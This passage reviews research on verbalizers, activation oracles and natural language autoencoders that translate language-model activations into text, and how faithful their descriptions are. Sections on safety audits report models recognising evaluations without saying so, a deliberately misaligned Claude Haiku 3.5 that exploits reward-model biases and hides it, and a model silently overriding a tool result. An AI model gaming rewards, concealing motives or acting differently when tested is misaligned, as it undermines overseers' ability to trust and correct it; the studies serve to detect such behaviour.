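Inversion is a stricter control than the plain text baseline because it starts from the same activations as the verbalizer. The inverter learned only to reproduce the original words, so its output should lose anything else the target model had computed. The scores hardly drop, so the words alone are enough to answer these questions. Recovering the words would be enough to explain LIT's scores, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

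### Facts that only the target has learned

To test whether a verbalizer can extract the target model's knowledge, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the target had learned. They created PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They had commercial language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on these texts. At test time, the target's input is only "My name is" followed by a name, so it doesn't contain the answers.

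The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name. In the shuffled version, each person gets someone else's attributes. In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are invented words. The table gives accuracy for the country of origin.

| What the target learned | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan (original) | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
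| Mohammad Aziz is from France (shuffled) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria (fantasy) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two rows allow a comparison that the text-only baseline couldn't. Both use the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz", but the two targets have learned different things about him. A verbalizer that read the target's knowledge would score about equally well in both rows. LIT did well only when anybody might guess the answer from the name.

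Li and colleagues then marked LIT's answers for the shuffled target against the original attributes. Its score on country rose from 0.03 to 0.94. So when the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer still nearly always answered "Pakistan". Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was drawing on its own knowledge.

That is the most likely explanation, but this test doesn't rule out another. The target also began as an ordinary Llama, and training on a few hundred texts about a French Mohammad Aziz may not have erased its old association between the name and Pakistan. If its activations still carried that association, "Pakistan" would be an accurate reading of them. In either case, the verbalizer didn't report what the target had just learned.

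The zeros in the fantasy row are less conclusive than they look. The target had learned the facts, since it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly 86% of the time. But it had to retrieve the country to complete that sentence, and it may not do so when it processes "My name is Gravos Brixuna". The fact would then be stored in the weights but missing from the activations that the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer would also have had to spell "Veloria", a word it had never seen. A probe trained on a larger fantasy dataset got between 18% and 38% of the attributes right, with at most ten possible answers for each, so the activations probably contained some of the information but not much.

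### A verbalizer that knows more than the target

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement. They trained the verbalizer on a larger set of fantasy people and used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on them, as the target. The target's activations can't contain these people's attributes, such as their favourite foods, so a verbalizer that reports only what the activations contain should score zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50.

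Some of this must be guesswork. With ten equally common answers, a single guess is right 10% of the time, which is close to LIT's 12% on country. Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, and five independent guesses would include the right answer 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). So these scores don't show that the verbalizer recognised each person. But guessing from a list of invented foods requires knowing the list, and only the verbalizer had learned it.

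In a companion experiment, both models had learned about the fantasy people. Averaged over the six attributes, the scores were:

| Method | Target had learned the facts | Target had not |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Taking the knowledge away from the target did not lower the scores. The comparison is imperfect because the companion experiment tested people who weren't in the verbalizer's training data. Even so, a researcher who ran only that experiment could easily have reported that verbalizers recover about a quarter of a target's private facts.

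Li and colleagues list two main limits. Their models have about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a larger verbalizer might be more or less faithful. Most of their tests ask for short factual answers, although two tasks about identifying a person gave similar results. They also took nearly all the activations from the first half of the network, so they would have missed facts that the target retrieves later in the network.

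### Can better verbalizers read added knowledge?

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the PersonaQA test with activation oracles. They built their own version, with 100 people and shuffled attributes, because the original dataset wasn't public. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's own training contained the facts.

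On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for an oracle with the full training mixture. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. These scores are low, but the highest achievable scores may be low too, because the open models seem to have learned the facts in a brittle way. They answered over 80% of direct questions about the people correctly but were close to chance when the same questions had yes-or-no answers.

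Training also teaches an oracle to give short, plausible answers, and that alone would raise its score. Running the trained oracle on the original model's activations for the same names would show how much of the 14% is guessing. The earlier tests of these oracles on secret words, such as "moon", are stronger evidence, because the oracle was right 21% of the time and a guesser would have had to choose from every word in the language.

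Success with implanted facts may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its activations so strongly that the subject is detectable even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. Karvonen and colleagues diluted the secret-word training with 90% ordinary chat to reduce this effect, but a recently implanted fact may still be unusually easy to read.

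Later work tried verbalizers on behaviour that nobody had implanted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses by language models and edited the prompts to see what had caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

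A second language model then predicted, from the transcript, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (a verbalizer trained by having another model rebuild the vector from its text) or the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone. This held for both target models and for predictors from three developers. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the changes hurt accuracy about as often as they helped.

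The descriptions may still contain information from the activations despite a null result like this. The predictor had to work out what caused a behaviour, and descriptions of single activations rarely mention causes. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Jakkli and colleagues ran a more direct test, using identical words with different internal states. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. From the model's reasoning on both, they picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases. It gave the same answer for the complete and incomplete versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems. The test assumes that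 the activations for these neutral phrases still record whether a fact was missing, since otherwise no verbalizer could have passed.

The oracles did better in two other tests. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model with a vector for "pirate", so weakly that the text barely changed. The oracle detected a shift, but a language model that read the text did not. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle and Qwen3-8B itself why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the last fifty activations, higher than Qwen3-8B with the full text, but 1.26 with only the final activation.

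In both cases the oracle outperformed a reader that had the text, as expected if the oracle has information the reader lacks. The margins are small and the tests narrow, but the results are evidence against the view that verbalizers only repeat the input. Current oracles seem to pick up some of the target's internal state, but they also seem to answer just as fluently when they have picked up none of it.

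### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Most of these verbalizers began as copies of their target model. This might help them interpret the target's activations, but it also makes it hard to say whether the information in an answer came from those activations or from the verbalizer itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, which is that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

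They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B. They trained several models to take in a sparse autoencoder feature's vector and write a short label for the inputs that activate the feature, such as "city names". A learned conversion adapted Llama's vectors for models whose own vectors have a different length or layout. They then tested every model on features it hadn't seen and on ordinary activations, which none of the models had trained on. The table shows both results as scores out of 100. For features, a judge model scored the labels against existing ones. For activations, the score measures how well a label predicts where the vector is active.

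| Explainer | Unseen features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (an earlier release) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained further as an assistant) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion starting from random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer: copy the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

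On ordinary activations, the target explained itself far better than Qwen or the much larger Llama 70B did, and both of those did worse than copying a label. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did as well as the target. Li, Guo and colleagues think the advantage depends on how similar the two models' activations are, and a result from the 70B model supports this. Fitting its conversion in advance, so that the target's vectors resembled its own, raised its score from 12.6 to 33.8. The benefit therefore comes from using the same coordinates, which a closely related model also does, so "privileged access" is a misleading name for it.

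Some of these scores are also partly circular. The labels used for training came from an automated method, and the language model that predicted activity from a label had learned from labels of the same kind. On unseen features, the target's own labels scored slightly higher by this measure (45.1) than the existing labels that served as the correct answers (43.3). The measure is still informative because the predictions have to match real activity, but a model could gain a few points just by writing labels in the style that the predicting model handles best.

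The team's other tests avoid this problem because an experiment determines the correct answer. In one, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". An explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. After training, Qwen was exactly right about itself 83.4% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. When the task was to predict the effect of replacing one of Qwen's activations, Qwen was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

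Qwen may have done well on the hints without examining any internal state. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. In the PersonaQA tests, answering from the verbalizer's own knowledge was the error the researchers were trying to detect. Here it gives the right result because the verbalizer and the target have the same knowledge. A high score for self-explanation therefore doesn't show that a model can observe itself.

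There is also negative evidence. In work by Song and others, cited by Barez and colleagues, language models guessed other models' sampling temperature at least as well as their own. This test is weak because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network could detect the setting only from the words it had already written.

### What shared weights give and what they contaminate

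A verbalizer clearly reads a vector better when its weights are the same, or nearly the same, as those of the model that produced the vector. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 in accuracy on the six sets of factual questions, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama verbalizer. Its answers were fluent but had little to do with the text. Given activations from a sentence about paella and the Balearic Islands, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. Li and colleagues say better training might fix this, and Qwen's results on Llama's features suggest that it would, at least in part.

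A verbalizer that is nearly a copy of the target can also finish a computation that the target has begun. In another test by Li and colleagues, the target read a description of a person that ended with "Their name is", and the verbalizer had learned different facts about the same people. Using activations from the target's last layers, the verbalizer got part of the name correct in up to 14% of cases. In those layers the target was about to write the first name, and the verbalizer only had to complete that step. The information came from the target, but they point out that the logit lens would have been a simpler way to get it.

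The drawback is that a copy also inherits the target's knowledge and habits. In *When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026), researchers trained five copies of Qwen3-8B, each to hide one word, such as "leaf" or "moon". They built an oracle from each copy and another from the original model. The original model's oracle could often name the hidden words. The oracle built from the copy trained to hide "leaf" mostly failed to name "leaf", though it could still read other words.

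The failing oracle had received the information. A probe on its late layers could still identify the word, and the word's probability of being the oracle's answer dropped only in the later part of the network. The oracle was also usually confident in its wrong answer, so its confidence did not help identify errors.

These results favour a verbalizer that is closely related to the target but hasn't learned the information it is asked to report. The original model's oracle meets both conditions for a secret added by later training, as does an oracle that reads invented biographies from a fine-tuned copy. If such a verbalizer reports the information correctly, the answer can't have been recalled from its own training, though it may be a guess.

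For most of what a model has learned, there is no related model that shares its coordinates but lacks the same knowledge. Models that share its coordinates were usually trained on much the same text, and a model trained on different text may need a conversion that loses part of the vector. Li and colleagues suggest using models whose training data ended at different dates, so that only the target has learned about recent events. They also propose collecting inputs to which the two models give different answers. If the verbalizer's answer changes to match the target's when it receives the target's activations, and the question and text stay the same, the activations must have caused the change.

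## If a description lets the vector be rebuilt, is the description true?

Most of the tests in the last section depended on researchers knowing the right answer, often because they had planted it, but nobody knows the right answer for most activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed a method that can score descriptions without it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) score a description by how closely a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's words alone. A mostly false description can still get a high score.

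### How the round trip works

Both parts of an NLA begin as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h replaces the embedding of a placeholder token, and it writes four or five short snippets that form the description z. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one h came from. It receives z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned map turns its final activation into the rebuilt vector ĥ(z).

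An unmodified verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives such an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

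Next comes reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and in its basic form the reward for each one is

reward(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The reward doesn't require readable English, so training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

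Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is an average over many activations, and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Claude's summaries start the training and also influence the final descriptions. The prompt asks Claude what the model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it "deliberately leads the witness". Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses. The verbalizer learns from them what a description should contain, and the penalty keeps it close to their style. When a finished NLA describes a model as expecting or suspecting something, those words may come partly from Claude.

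### What the descriptions have uncovered

NLA descriptions have led researchers to several findings they could confirm in other ways. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to the user as Russian even before the user's message mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This made them suspect faulty training data, and they later found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies in the original language. The descriptions didn't have to be right in every detail to be useful here, because they suggested a hypothesis the researchers could check.

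In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but the graph supported only their account of how the model reached 491.

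The reconstructor also makes a more direct test possible, because it can turn an edited description into a vector. When Opus 4.6 has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it tends to end on "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activation:

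Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared. About half of the attempts succeeded, and the new rhyme was "mouse" about as often as "house". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the token that ended the formula. Steering with the difference produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

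This is better evidence that the activation carried something about the reward. However, Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the model might react to the added vector as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original state was a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

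Some evidence suggests that NLAs can convey privileged information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. So the descriptions gave it information that ordinary prompting did not. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information wasn't hidden from every reader.

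### Unspoken suspicions and hidden motives

Anthropic uses NLAs in safety audits to look for things that a model represents but doesn't write. One concern is that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. To measure this recognition, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took fifty random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had a language model flag NLA descriptions that referred to an evaluation. They counted a transcript as aware if it had at least one flag. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% for ordinary conversations.

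Nobody can observe directly whether the model believed it was in a test. The researchers therefore changed three things that ought to affect such a belief:

- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- They steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly.
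- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they object that a state recording how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes. The objection is fair for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts. It is less convincing for steering, because the steering vector came from prompts stating that the model was being tested.

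The percentages also depend on the choice of fifty tokens. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of a false alarm, 26% of transcripts would count as aware from false alarms alone. False alarms probably don't explain the whole difference, because the rate for ordinary conversations is low, but the figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model is suspicious. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks showed no sign of it.

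In a separate experiment, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This model had learned from fake documents that the reward models used to score AI answers share 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to exploit 47 of them and hide that it did so. With NLA descriptions but no access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of its investigations. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

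The verbalizer in this experiment began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned from the fake documents. As in the PersonaQA tests, a correct description could have come from the verbalizer's memory. Some evidence against this is that an NLA for a later layer often named individual biases but didn't mention reward models, although its verbalizer had started with the same knowledge. An auditor may not care whether the information came from the target or the verbalizer, since both learned it in the same training. But the source matters for any claim about what the target was computing while it wrote a recipe.

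### Informative descriptions with mostly false claims

NLAs also make many false claims. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. Claims about a text's theme are more reliable than claims about its details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner (2026) reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details.

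The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models do worse. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions. Yet a language model that read only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gave the real name of someone with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description gave several wrong names, but a reader could still tell the passage was about somebody's real name.

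Better reconstruction didn't make the claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

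Zhang and Turner also tested how much the warm start matters. They trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods:

| Summaries used for the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

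Almost every claim from the second NLA was wrong about the text, yet it rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the first, possibly because Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of the normal summaries, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn to use.

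Training did remove some irrelevant material. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help the reconstructor tell them apart, and it took space in a description of limited length. A false statement that varies with the activation can be useful to the reconstructor, so the reward doesn't favor removing it.

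### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by distinguishing identifying a state from characterising it. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. Those example words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the vector. The claim about softening bad news describes what the state does, and it could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

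Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general result. Let π be a rule that rewrites every description without making any two the same, for example by exchanging "dog" and "birch" throughout. The verbalizer V applies the rule to whatever it writes, and the reconstructor R undoes it before reading:

V′(h) = π(V(h))

R′(z) = R(π⁻¹(z))

R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

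Every rebuilt vector and reconstruction score is the same as before, but a person reading the descriptions would now think that texts about spaniels were about trees. A reconstruction score, however high, therefore cannot show that the words have their ordinary meanings. The reason to trust the words is that the warm start and the penalty make such a wholesale swap unlikely in practice.

Reconstruction may still be a rough guide to truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt vectors became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the vector more than deleting a false one, though the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text worsened the vector more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim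 is to the subject, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with claims about the model's reasoning.

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader reject a false account. A language model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set that included versions with one or two altered claims. With the NLA descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, on a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from.

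Since the transcript is available anyway, a more relevant test is whether the descriptions reveal something that can't be determined from it. In a second experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. A probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Flipping one claim at a time

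Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looks for the individual claims that a reconstruction depends on. The method changes, or flips, one claim, leaves the rest of the description alone and compares the scores:

r(z) = (cos(ĥ(z), h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c changed)

Here cos is the cosine between the rebuilt vector and the original, and floor is the average cosine for mismatched pairs, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A claim is grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.

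Suppose the text is "At dawn the spaniel's bark woke the street" and the description is "A dog barks at midnight on a street". With invented numbers and a floor of 0.20, the test might give:

| Change to the description | Cosine | r | Drop in r | Is the original claim grounded? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.85 | | | |
| "dog" becomes "fox" | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
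| "midnight" becomes "noon" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| "street" becomes "beach" | 0.872 | 0.84 | 0.01 | No | Yes |

"Dog" is both grounded and true. "Street" is true, but the reconstruction doesn't depend on it, so it may have been a lucky guess. If the description also mentioned a red collar, and changing "red" to "blue" didn't affect the reconstruction, that claim would be neither grounded nor true.

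"Midnight" is the hardest case to interpret. The word may be grounded because midnight is closer to dawn than noon is, in which case replacing it with "dawn" should improve the reconstruction. Or the verbalizer and reconstructor may have come to use "midnight" for something unrelated.

Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Yet the descriptions as a whole rebuilt the activations well (r = 0.84). Paraphrasing them reduced r only to 0.75, but masking their content words reduced it to 0.04. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text and little on specific facts.

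The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Descriptions also often repeat themselves, so changing one claim may leave the same information elsewhere in the text. But careless editing can inflate the figure. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made invalid changes almost a third of the time, mostly by rewriting too much, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

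A forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reports a much larger effect from changing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once. In the post's NLA for a Qwen model, this lowered FVE by an average of 0.219, compared with 0.072 for changing the topics and style, even though about 90% of the original specifics were false. A wrong name can still convey the right theme, so changing every name also removes much of the gist. In the post's example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which changes the subject from maps to payments. This could explain why the result seems to contradict Dingeto's.

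### Words with a private meaning

Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories to find out whether an NLA's words can acquire private meanings. Each story gave a character's name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point between the object and the activity, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The description put Mia at a market with a mirror, yet r was 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered r by about 0.1, while changing the correct name lowered it by only 0.01. The description also said, falsely, that Mia went on to paint. The activation couldn't have contained the activity, but changing "paint" lowered r by 0.14.

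The two halves of an NLA learn together, and training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor. The word "market" can therefore come to mean something unrelated to markets. Dingeto calls this a private code and found one in all five runs of standard training.

An independent reconstructor, one that has never trained on this verbalizer's descriptions, can expose such a code. When Dingeto used one, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts of the stories fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims remained grounded, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. The same test would help with "midnight" in the dog example. The word should stay grounded if it helps rebuild the vector because midnight is close to dawn, but not if it is a private code.

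It is less clear whether larger NLAs develop private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered their parts and translated them into French, and found only small losses in FVE. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact phrasing. But translation would turn "market" into "marché", so a code in which "market" stood for a forest might well survive it.

Denamganaï tested for private codes more directly by using a reconstructor from another NLA family. With the released Qwen NLA, this substitute did no worse than the reconstructor that had trained with the verbalizer. With the Gemma NLA, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that it and the verbalizer partly relied on a private code. Neither NLA was good at separating true descriptions from similar false ones, so private codes can't be the main reason for that weakness.

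### Changing what the reward pays for

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to asking the reconstructor for a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description reveals only that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, as all four directions do, so the best single guess is no better than before. For vectors of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

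2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. In this example it is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the original was horizontal now helps. The reward adds up the errors across many noise levels:

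R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here ε is the added noise, x_λ is the noisy activation, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise. On three open models, the descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims and were about as useful for answering questions about the text:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
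|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a clear improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The four-direction example shows why the usual reward misses some information, but not why the new reward should produce fewer falsehoods. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording.

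A more obvious remedy is to reward true statements. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a reward for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 training steps, the share of names and numbers that matched the source rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while FVE hardly changed. At least some of the false details were therefore unnecessary for reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing instead had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that too much ordinary training could make descriptions worse. For example, descriptions became less likely to include a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction was still improving.

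Both kinds of fact-checking compare the description with the input text, which the researcher already has, so they may do little to test claims about the model's reasoning. A reader who finds all the checkable details correct might then trust those claims too much.

### Changing the target model

Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target's training, it adds small linear predictors that must read chosen facts from the activations:

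loss = L_text + w · L_facts

L_text is the usual error in predicting text, L_facts is the error of the added predictors, and w is the weight on L_facts. The target learns to store the chosen facts where a simple probe can read them.

In the artificial stories, descriptions from new NLAs for these models were almost always correct about the chosen facts, and private codes disappeared in all five runs. The description of Mia's story now mentioned the forest and the compass, and changing either lowered r by about 0.3. It also included a made-up acorn for the ending, but changing that did not change r.

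RECAP was less successful on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. There, 44% of the relevant words in the NLA's descriptions occurred in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. A new probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The score hardly fell, but the probe still ranked the claims correctly 95% of the time, whereas without RECAP it did no better than chance.

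Any harm to Pythia's text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. But RECAP has to be part of the target's training, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. RECAP also shows only that a fact is stored, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

RECAP also lacks much of what makes NLAs attractive, because the researcher decides which facts the activations should hold and then confirms that they are there. It could help monitor known risks, but an auditor couldn't use it to find a motive that nobody had thought to include.

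### Reading for themes

Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for themes instead of single claims, and trying to corroborate findings by other methods before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, because they found that these were more often true when checked against the text. Like asking an activation oracle the same question ten times, this filters out one-off inventions but not consistent errors.

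Corroboration made the Russian replies convincing, but Šekrst and Geld object that it is hardest to get where NLAs are most needed. Researchers could confirm the misaligned Haiku's motive because other researchers had put it there. There is no comparable record of motives for a deployed model that might be deceiving its developers.

They therefore want researchers to report what identifies a state separately from what the state supposedly does, and to label untested claims about what it does as hypotheses. They also want researchers to publish the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum error rate for the other claims. That figure may be a poor guide, because claims about a model's reasoning are often broad, and NLAs are more reliable on broad themes than on details.

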